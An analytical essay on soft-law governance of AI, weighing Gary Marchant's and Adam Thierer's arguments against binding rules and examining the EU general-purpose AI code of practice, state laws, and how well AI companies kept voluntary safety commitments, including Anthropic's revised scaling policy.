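# Soft law for AI: Gary Marchant, Adam Thierer and the case against binding rules

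## What soft law is, and what Marchant and Thierer each mean by it

Soft law consists of guidelines, technical standards, codes of conduct and similar instruments that set expectations but that no government directly enforces. Much of AI governance takes this form. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, both argue that soft law should remain the default for AI because binding rules arrive too late or stifle too much. Critics reply that soft law has no force and mostly serves the companies that write it.

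### The definitions

In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) defines soft law as instruments that "set substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". "Substantive" is broad here, since Marchant includes even very general statements of principle. The word "directly" matters because soft law can still be enforced indirectly. An insurer may refuse to cover a company that ignores a voluntary standard, and a court may treat the same lapse as evidence of carelessness. The standard is still soft law, because no official can punish the company simply for departing from it.

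Thierer defines hard law first. In Thierer (2020), *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*, a study of information and communications technology, hard law consists of binding rules that an authority formally issues through accepted procedures, such as statutes, regulations and treaties. Soft law lacks "the same degree of enforceability". Thierer places it on a continuum and acknowledges that scholars contest the term.

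The two definitions classify nearly every real instrument the same way, but the examples given with them differ in emphasis. Marchant's 2019 list consists largely of private documents such as professional guidelines and codes of conduct. Thierer's list begins with tools that officials use: guidance documents, workshops, informal consultations, and "sandboxes", in which a firm tries out a product under special regulatory arrangements. His list makes soft law look like a way for agencies to govern when they cannot or will not make a formal rule.

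For AI, the main instruments include:

- technical standards, such as the P7000 series of the IEEE, a large engineering society, which had by 2019 approved work on fourteen standards covering subjects from algorithmic bias to fail-safe design;
- principles agreed among governments, such as the AI Principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019;
- risk frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of a system, which Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, calls sensible;
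- expert declarations, such as the 23 principles that AI researchers and others agreed at Asilomar, California, in 2017;
- the shared commitments of a membership body, such as the "Tenets" of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded and which charities and academic groups later joined;
- agency guidance, such as the US Department of Transportation's third set of guidelines on automated vehicles, which Ryan Hagemann, a co-author of Thierer's, picks out as the best illustration of the method in the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*;
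- certification, as when auditors certify a company against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI;
- a company's own principles, such as the seven that Google announced in June 2018.

Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach extend the category further to include "process soft law", which covers oversight arrangements inside a company's board and even ethical rules that engineers code into a machine. Including the coded rules seems a stretch, since they constrain the machine but don't set expectations for anyone.

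### Self-regulation, deregulation and co-regulation

Self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules, is only one kind of soft law on Thierer's list, though people often treat the two as the same thing. NIST is a federal agency, and governments adopted the OECD principles. The complaint that soft law lets companies grade themselves therefore fits Google's seven principles much better than it fits the NIST framework, even if companies had some influence on that framework.

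Thierer classes deregulation as hard law, because repealing a rule or shrinking an agency takes a formal and binding act, just as making the rule did. A statute that repealed every existing AI rule would therefore be hard law. So somebody can favour soft law for new problems without wanting to repeal anything.

Co-regulation overlaps with soft law. Thierer quotes the stock phrase "government steers and industry rows" to describe it. Officials start a process and set its outline, then leave companies and other interested parties to negotiate the details. This usually happens through a multistakeholder process, in which companies, officials, academics and civil groups negotiate with the aim of reaching consensus. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, has convened many of these. They vary in whether they end in a decision or only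 in discussion, and in whether they are open to anyone or have membership rules.

Thierer thinks it is a mistake to treat hard and soft law as an either-or choice, because soft law so often develops "in the shadow of hard law". He is right, and this makes it hard to measure what soft law achieves alone. Much depends on what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate, which may lose some goodwill if no statute backs the process, or hear from a regulator if one does.

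### Two hard cases

Several AI developers publish safety policies, which state the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will apply. Marchant's definition of soft law covers these policies, and his 2019 paper has a separate heading for company initiatives. But the company that must follow the policy also writes it and can change it alone. Hagemann argues in the American Action Forum essay that the multistakeholder process makes soft law's expectations legitimate, and a policy that a company drafts by itself has not gone through that process. A safety policy is best classed as a weak form of soft law. It is more than a press release because the promise is public, and Marchant points out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that announced a commitment and then failed to keep it.

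The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many uses, is harder to classify. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code's three chapters follow duties in the AI Act, a binding EU regulation. The transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider of such models, while the safety and security chapter concerns only the few whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

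A provider that signs the code can show compliance with the Act by adhering to it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported.

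For its first year the code had no enforcer. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on model providers. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it can also require a provider to take a model off the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way", which would make the code a standard even for companies that refused to sign it.

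Others have begun to treat the code as if it were law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter asking EU leaders to ensure that both the Act and the code are "fully enforced", with fines and removal from the market as the last steps. In October the Commission's publications office published a study of one commitment in the code, on who inside a company must answer for systemic risk. The study, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), interprets the commitment as lawyers read a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text. The commitment also requires a provider to describe in its Safety and Security Framework how it divides this responsibility. A signatory's safety policy, which elsewhere would be a private promise, therefore becomes part of its case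 that it has obeyed a binding act.

Both definitions still count the code as soft law. It has a formal text and came out of a recognised procedure, but it lacks Thierer's third mark, since no company breaks the law merely by declining to sign. In Marchant's terms, the government enforces the Act directly and the code only through the Act. The code cannot serve as evidence that voluntary norms work well without binding ones, because companies have signed it to make an existing legal duty easier to meet. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes similar hybrids in American states, where legislatures point developers toward the NIST framework or ISO 42001 instead of writing their own technical requirements.

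### Marchant

Marchant worked on earlier technologies, including genomics and nanotechnology, before turning to AI. He directs Arizona State's Center for Law, Science and Innovation, and in 2011 he edited a book with the engineer Braden Allenby and the ethicist Joseph Herkert on the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The book grew out of the university's "Pacing Project", which received money from the National Science Foundation, according to ASU News' *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight*. In his own essay in the book, Marchant looks for ways to speed up the law rather than arguing for soft law. His options include statutes that expire unless legislators renew them, specialised technology courts, quicker procedures for agency rules, and self-regulation under an agency's supervision.

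Marchant's emphasis had shifted by the 2019 paper, which UCLA's law school published. He now expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, barring a disaster, and concluded that soft law would have to fill the gap. He calls it a "second best solution" and "often the only game in town". Readers of the slogan tend to miss that he also thinks there may be "slivers of the overall AI enterprise" that suit traditional regulation, "and these should certainly be pursued". Much of the paper then discusses ways to fix soft law's weaknesses. One is a Governance Coordinating Committee, which Marchant and Wallach had proposed to track the many overlapping programs, spot the gaps between them and bring the parties together.

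Arizona State then ran a research project on AI soft law, with money from the Charles Koch Foundation. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) introduce a journal issue that came out of the project's workshops, the first of which met in Washington in January 2020. The project also built a database of 634 soft-law programs. Gutierrez and Marchant explain in *How soft law is used in AI governance* that the database is meant to help officials weigh soft law's strengths against its weaknesses. Marchant's latest proposal, *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, is for American states to pass laws that protect a company from some lawsuits or penalties if it follows a recognised private standard. Hard law would then give companies a reason to follow soft law.

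### Thierer

Thierer spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, before moving to R Street. His best-known book, *Permissionless Innovation*, gave its name to the principle behind the rest of his work, that people should be free to build and try new technology without prior approval unless somebody shows that it will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which restricts a technology until its makers show that it is safe enough. The 2023 study compares the two to presumptions in a criminal trial, with precaution treating an invention as guilty until proven innocent and permissionless innovation treating it as innocent until proven guilty.

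The trial metaphor favors Thierer's argument a little too much, because it describes the strictest form of precaution. The best-known official statement of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says only that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Many rules are stricter than that but stop short of a general ban until safety is proven.

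Permissionless innovation still leaves room for hard law. Thierer keeps product recalls, consumer-protection agencies such as the FTC, and the ordinary law of contracts, negligence and defective products. These mostly apply after a product is on the market and something has gone wrong. Thierer objects to rules that make a developer seek clearance first.

Thierer described the rise of soft law before he recommended it. In the 2018 law-review article *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, Hagemann, Skees and Thierer announced the "twilight of the traditional regulatory system" and its gradual replacement by informal governance. They thought this would happen "for better or worse", and suggested ways to restrain soft law's greatest risks. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs* (2020), Thierer gave soft law a more positive role. A rival school, "responsible innovation", wants developers to anticipate ethical problems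 before a product becomes widely available. As the Mercatus Center's *Soft Law* summarises the argument, soft law reconciles the two camps by bringing ethical concerns into the design process through negotiation and codes of conduct, without requiring permits.

Thierer's 2020 study appeared in an Arizona State symposium on the lessons of soft law for AI. He was one of four scholars whom the organisers asked for foundational essays, according to the Technology Liberation Front's *New Jurimetrics Article* (2021). Two R Street Institute papers then applied the whole scheme to AI in 2023. The second, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), treats building human values into AI as a continuing process shaped by many parties, which is a reason to prefer norms that are easy to revise.

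### Where they part

Marchant and Thierer can sound interchangeable on soft law. Marchant writes in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* that it "may be the worst form of governance, except for all the others", borrowing Churchill's remark about democracy. The Mercatus summary of Thierer's book ends with nearly the same line. Thierer has also called soft law second-best. Mueller and Yoo (2026) have since applied the phrase to voluntary standards in *Taking Standards Seriously*, arguing that practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach.

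Marchant considers soft law second best to enforceable public regulation that could keep up with the technology. Nobody can regulate AI as a whole that way, so soft law is the substitute, but Marchant wants governments to regulate particular uses this way where they can. Thierer called soft law second best while comparing it with an alternative that "in many cases may be no governance scheme whatsoever". By 2023 he was presenting soft-law methods as the better way to balance safety and innovation. He puts the freedom to build first and sees soft law as the way to attach responsibility to it.

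They also disagree about soft law turning into regulation. Marchant describes soft law as sometimes a transitional phase that "hardens" into regulation, and he counts the experience people gain along the way as a benefit. Thierer sees hardening as the danger. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its principles bound no private company, so it was soft law by Thierer's three criteria. Thierer found many of its recommendations unobjectionable as best practices, but he attacked the document, largely because legislators and agencies might turn it into mandates.

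If legislatures could write and revise AI rules as quickly as the technology changes, Marchant would lose his main reason for preferring soft law. Thierer would still have his, because even a prompt and well-informed licensing scheme would make people ask permission.

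## The argument against binding AI rules, premise by premise

The case against binding AI rules rests on five premises:

1. AI changes faster than governments can make rules.
2. It crosses industries and agencies, and it raises concerns that no regulator covers.
3. Its risks are uncertain, so early rules will miss their targets.
4. Broad rules cost more, in lost innovation, burdens on small firms and national competitiveness, than waiting does.
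5. Existing law, courts and product recalls catch harms afterwards.

Thierer uses all five premises. Marchant's 2019 paper relies on pace, breadth and uncertainty, and mentions international competition only to explain why governments hesitate to slow their own industries. The premises support Marchant's conclusion, soft law by default with some binding rules, much better than they support Thierer's demand that restrictions wait for proof of serious harm.

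### The pacing problem

Formal rulemaking takes months and often years, so an agency may still be writing rules for one product when its maker launches the next. In the April 2023 R Street Institute study, Thierer adds that public demand worsens this lag, because people who have used a new tool expect a better one soon. Partisan deadlock in Congress worsens it further. Marchant's example is nanotechnology. Around 2006 he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only hard law could govern it, and in 2021 he reported that the United States still had no hard law specific to it.

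That story shows legislators failing to act. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, better shows how technology can outpace a law. It would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that within months the Chinese startup DeepSeek had released a leading model whose base model apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill.

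Winter and Bullock conclude that legislators should write statutes differently. A statute can set the aim and let an agency define which models are covered, since an agency can update the definition faster than a legislature can. A statute can also require companies to reduce a risk and let them choose how. The pacing problem is therefore a good argument against putting technical details in statutes, but a much weaker one against having statutes at all.

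Delegating to agencies also has drawbacks. An earlier draft of SB 1047 had a more easily updated definition, and legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure startups that the bill would not cover them. Agencies can also be slow. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes "ossification", in which procedures pile up until agencies avoid making rules and issue guidance instead. Dickinson, a law professor who opposes most technology-specific legislation, objects to this shift because guidance is less transparent and leaves regulators less accountable. That objection should concern Thierer, whose list of soft-law tools starts with agency guidance.

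Some of the lag is also deliberate. Nelson (2025), in *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, argues that technology companies create it as a business strategy. Uber, for example, entered markets where the law on alternatives to taxis was undeveloped, then argued that its service belonged to a new legal category. But AI developers have had fewer specific rules to evade than Uber, so evasion probably explains less of the lag in AI regulation.

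### Breadth

In November 2017 Elon Musk called for governments to regulate AI "like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars". Marchant objected that governments regulate each of those very differently. AI is used in all of them, and it raises concerns beyond the health, safety and environmental risks that agencies usually handle. Marchant lists unemployment, relationships between people and machines, biased algorithms and superintelligence. Soft law has an advantage here because a standards body can take up any of these subjects without waiting for a legislature to authorize it.

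All this counts against a single AI statute or a single AI agency, but not against binding rules for self-driving cars from the agency that already regulates cars. Where no regulator covers a concern, a legislature can assign it to one. Marchant accepts most of this, which is why he supports piecemeal regulation, and the premise doesn't justify a stronger conclusion when Thierer uses it.

### Uncertainty

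Dickinson argues that early regulators end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". For example, Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Such mistakes also tend to last, because companies and officials build their routines around whatever rule comes first.

Winter and Bullock, who supply that example, accept nearly all of this and still want some binding rules now. They argue that if governments don't know what advanced AI will do, governments should require developers to report what they find. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, they say, roughly five companies would have had to email the Commerce Department every few months. That description understates the work, since somebody has to run the tests being reported, but the largest developers already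 test their models. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a poor reason to oppose a reporting rule, which is meant to give governments the information they lack.

Waiting can also lead to poorly designed rules. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and Winter and Bullock expect a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will miss its chance to respond proportionately. It may then regulate harshly and incompetently. Similarly, Marchant wrote in 2019 that a disaster might trigger a "drastic and no doubt poorly-matched regulatory response".

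### The cost of rules and the cost of waiting

The losses from a restriction are hard to see because they are largely things that nobody builds. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, lists lost products, higher prices, slower growth, fewer jobs and the loss of what engineers would have learned by trial and error. Nuclear power is the usual example. Winter and Bullock largely accept it and think air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear energy would have saved.

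Europe is the usual example for digital technology. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in early 2025 that Europe's digital rules had left it "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Europe's approach had "devastated the European digital economy", and that small firms struggle most with the paperwork. He also expects developers to move to whichever country treats them best.

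European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 percent, according to *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024). Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, attributes the gap to four European weaknesses rather than to regulation, and the United States does well in all four areas. In her account, Europe's digital market is still fragmented, its capital markets are underdeveloped, its bankruptcy laws punish failure, and it lacks an immigration policy that would bring in foreign talent.

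This greatly weakens Thierer's European example, but it doesn't show that regulation is cheap. Bradford mostly compares rules on privacy, antitrust and online content, and requiring AI developers to get approval before every release could cost far more. Thierer testified a year after the article appeared but didn't address Bradford's four causes. He cited two newspaper articles as evidence of the damage to Europe.

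Nelson goes further than Bradford and calls governance an essential component of innovation. One of Nelson's examples is the NIST framework, which has version numbers, like software, so that officials can keep revising it. It is a good example of adaptable governance, but it is voluntary, so it supports Marchant's case at least as much as the case for binding rules. The cost premise is a strong argument against licensing but a weak one against a duty to publish a document.

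### Harms that existing law catches, and those it misses

Thierer would rely on recalls, lawsuits and existing statutes instead of new rules. In February 2023 the federal road-safety agency required Tesla to update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 cars, and the R Street Institute study presents this as a model for handling defects. The Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and similar statutes cover discrimination by algorithms as well as by people. Nelson agrees that existing law is often the quickest remedy, and points to the FTC's "Operation AI Comply", a 2024 campaign against companies that used AI to deceive people.

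This is hard to reconcile with the premise about breadth. Marchant names biased algorithms as a concern outside any agency's jurisdiction, but Thierer names several statutes that cover them. Thierer is right about hiring, lending and housing, but Marchant's point holds for a worker whose whole occupation disappears, because that worker has nobody to sue.

Speed is a problem for courts as well as for legislatures. If a rule comes too late because the product has changed, a court judgment years after the injury may come even later. The Tesla remedy worked because the company could reach every car, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it run) for anyone to download.

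Some dangerous acts also break no law. Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal, however much damage followed.

They also answer Thierer by name. They argue that nobody would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons and leave the courts to deal with the results, so anyone content to leave advanced AI to the market must doubt, at least tacitly, that it will ever become that dangerous.

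### Thierer's reply on catastrophic risk

Thierer has responded at length to this kind of argument, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that we cannot approach existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival, by trial and error. Thierer replies that this doesn't justify a general policy of precaution, and Bostrom himself concedes that stopping technological development would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. Thierer asks whether global controls would work and whether they would create a bigger danger than the one they address. He thinks most countries would refuse to stop and that code would be much harder to track than uranium. Enforcement could also require mass surveillance. Elsewhere he calls authoritarian control of computing "a very real existential risk" and the danger from powerful general AI a hypothetical one.

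Thierer does make exceptions. He accepts that governments may need some precautionary regulation to avoid the "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" risks of autonomous weapons, and he says much the same of pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

These replies work best against proposals as sweeping as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman also accuse Sanders of contradicting himself, because his earlier proposals would have funded public programs from the AI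 industry's returns, which a pause would shrink. This criticism of the funding is fair, but it doesn't address whether superintelligence is dangerous. Most of Thierer's case against global controls doesn't apply to a duty to report test results, because that duty requires neither a world government nor mass surveillance.

### Who has to prove what

If all five premises are true as general tendencies, a broad AI statute written today would probably be slow, clumsy and expensive, and soft law would be a sensible default until conditions changed. Exceptions don't weaken this conclusion, because Marchant allows for them.

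Thierer's argument needs another premise. If restrictions must wait for proof of serious harm, developers can go ahead whenever the evidence is inconclusive, and none of the five premises justifies that. Uncertainty can't justify it, since the benefits of AI are uncertain too.

Thierer must also assume that wrongly restricting a safe technology usually does more damage than wrongly permitting a dangerous one. He comes close to stating this when he writes that "the greatest of all risks lies in efforts to avoid risk altogether". People can correct a bad product after its release and learn from it, but they can't learn from a product that is never released. Winter and Bullock tend to agree, arguing that new technologies have typically benefited society in the long run.

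For most software this seems right. A biased hiring tool does harm, but its maker can fix it and a court can compensate the applicants. The premise fails when nobody can undo the mistake, because then even a small chance of disaster may outweigh a likely benefit. Thierer concedes this by making an exception for irreversible and catastrophic risks. But the exception is hard to apply if developers don't have to test or report anything before release, because officials might learn that a system was dangerous only after it had done harm.

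### Marchant's forecast

In January 2019, Marchant ruled out comprehensive regulation "for some time", barring a disaster, and expected at best some "sporadic piecemeal" rules over the next few years. This was a reasonable guess. The European Commission had published an AI strategy in April 2018 without proposing any new rules, and a House of Lords report that month had called blanket AI regulation inappropriate at that stage.

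Europe then regulated without waiting for a disaster. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. "For some time" could cover five years, but the Act shows that AI's breadth doesn't make a general statute impossible. Legislators sorted uses by risk and left much of the detail to technical standards and the code of practice.

The Act's timetable gives more support to Marchant's premise about pace. Its bans on a few practices began to apply in February 2025, and its duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce those duties. Most of the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products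 that other EU safety laws cover, 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A central part of the Act will therefore first apply almost nine years after Marchant's forecast, and the postponement suggests that European governments also worry about cost.

But the law did catch up with general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and legislators added one during the negotiations. They may still have designed it badly. Winter and Bullock note that the Act regulates models instead of the companies that make them, and that it is often unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one with its own full set of duties.

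In the United States, the forecast has held at the federal level, while the states have passed the piecemeal rules. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report such risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar publication requirements. Winter and Bullock observe that these laws essentially require documents that companies were already producing voluntarily. Marchant described this hardening of voluntary practice into law. It weakens the premise that early rules will miss their targets, because legislators let a practice develop before making it compulsory.

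Colorado's experience with its 2024 AI law supports the case against binding rules. Governor Jared Polis signed the law while warning that it would create "a complex compliance regime", and legislators later voted to delay it, as Thierer reminded Congress.

### Preemption

As states began to legislate, Thierer turned to preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific rules for up to ten years. Thierer supported the moratorium, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

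In September Thierer asked Congress either to try again or to preempt state rules on frontier models (the most advanced systems) and state requirements for audits or impact assessments aimed at algorithmic bias. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money if Congress chose. He also allowed for "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection and discrimination, and could still decide how their own police, schools and election offices use AI.

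An act of Congress that did this would be hard law by Thierer's definition. That is consistent with his position, because he classes deregulation as hard law too, and permissionless innovation rules out requirements for prior approval, which a statute can forbid as well as impose. Congress did something similar in 1978, when it deregulated the airlines and barred states from regulating their prices and routes.

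The plan fits less well with his other arguments. Thierer complains that companies face a confusing patchwork of state rules, and also that California can set one standard for the whole country. But if every company follows the strictest state's rules, they all face one standard in practice. An April 2026 opinion piece in Gulf Today treats this as normal business, since many firms adopted California's privacy law as their national baseline. The patchwork complaint is stronger where states define a term such as "high risk" differently and a small firm has to pay lawyers to compare the definitions. The same piece cites booming AI investment and finds no serious evidence that state rules hurt innovation. But investment might have grown faster without the rules, many of which are too new to judge.

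Uncertainty is a harder problem for Thierer. If nobody knows which rules will work, that is a reason to let states try different ones, just as he wants companies to try different products. He answers that rules from large states spill over their borders, so other states never get to run a real experiment. This is plausible for a rule about training a frontier model, but much less so for an audit requirement that covers only employers in one state. A broadly worded preemption law might also displace the state liability shields that Marchant now proposes.

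Preemption also depends on Congress, and Thierer no longer expects Congress to act. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), published the day after the November midterm elections, he predicted that the new Democratic majority would prefer investigations to comprehensive AI legislation. He expected states to pass more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to start regulating robots. He thought smaller application providers would bear the greatest burden. If he is right, Congress will keep lagging behind the technology, as the pacing problem predicts, but states will legislate faster than he would like, which complicates the argument that lawmakers can't keep up.

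## Does soft law have any force?

Soft law is a sensible default only if companies behave differently because of it. Critics doubt that they do, since no official can punish a company for ignoring a guideline. Marchant largely concedes the point about punishment. He and Gutierrez call the lack of enforcement soft law's "main weakness", and in much of his work on AI, Marchant considers who else might enforce it.

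### What 634 programs promise

Soft law seldom mentions enforcement, according to the Arizona State database. The researchers used a scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field, and found 634 AI programs published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 percent of them in 2017 or later. *Soft law 2.0*, an essay from the same project on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 344 recommendations or strategies, 158 sets of principles, 60 standards and only 16 certification or voluntary programs.

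Public bodies created 36 percent of the programs. Only about 30 percent of all programs named any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, even under a broad definition that included training employees or appointing an internal "champion".

These figures describe the programs' written terms. The researchers didn't check whether anyone complied, and an industry may closely follow a guideline with no enforcement mechanism while ignoring one backed by a committee. The collection also ends almost four years before Anthropic published the first safety policy for frontier models, so it contains none of the documents that matter most for the riskiest systems.

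### Games, web pages and stem cells

Older technologies give better evidence, because enough time has passed to see what people did. In 1994, as lawmakers threatened to restrict violent video games, the American industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) to rate games by age. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo built controls into their consoles that read the rating and let parents block a game, which a label alone couldn't do. Thierer judges the scheme relatively effective, at least in longevity, visibility and adaptability, which is a weaker claim than saying it protected children.

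The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which Microsoft, AOL, British Telecom and others formed in 1999, tried something similar for the web. It asked site owners to label their own pages so that browsers could filter them. Few did, so parents had to choose between blocking unlabelled sites, which made up most of the web, and allowing them, which left almost nothing filtered. The scheme's backers eventually abandoned it.

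Marchant's favourite example of soft law working is stem-cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed the field's agreed standards. Scientists need to publish, so they have a reason to comply.

The video game industry and stem cell research each had a few gatekeepers who controlled something others needed and were willing to withhold it. The web had no such gatekeepers. Frontier AI, like the games industry, has few producers, but the largest developers can sell directly to their customers, so no one can deny them access to the market as console makers could with game publishers.

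### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

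The scores can understate or overstate what companies did. Eleven companies got zero for protecting their model weights, but a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. Above all, nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did about each commitment, which would help a little.

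The next large set of promises, the commitments from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, is easier to check. Each of the 20 companies that eventually joined agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so by late 2025. The eight include IBM and Samsung, which had published narrower documents, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

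The twelve frameworks that did appear commit their companies to rather little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The standard is harsh, since aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have promised much more. Many of the frameworks left the important decisions open with phrases such as "as appropriate".

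*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies obey their frameworks, but they can see how the texts change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from seven companies and found that 75 percent of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 percent of the material changes, the company's own account of the revision didn't clearly identify what had changed. That share falls to 30 percent if a vague mention is enough. Zhu counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a framework as a weakening, which raises the 75 percent somewhat, and used language models for much of the coding. Even so, the overall trend seems clearly toward weaker commitments.

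### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and served as a template for many of the others. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and the policy implied that the company would pause if it lacked them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer implies a unilateral pause.

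Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet.

The accompanying announcement (Anthropic, 2026) gives further reasons. The capability thresholds proved ambiguous, because Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but slower laboratory studies didn't settle whether the models were dangerous. US policy had shifted from safety towards competitiveness. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The announcement cites a report from the research organisation RAND that calls the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

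Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a public risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of goals it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

The old policy did have some force. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but it identifies a specific safeguard. Anthropic also says the measures came at reasonable cost. So the company followed the policy while compliance was manageable, and rewrote it before the harder requirements took effect.

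Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the promise was always weaker than many readers thought. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They disliked the change at first but warmed to it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. That argument is a fair defence of Anthropic, but it does little to support relying on unilateral promises. They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

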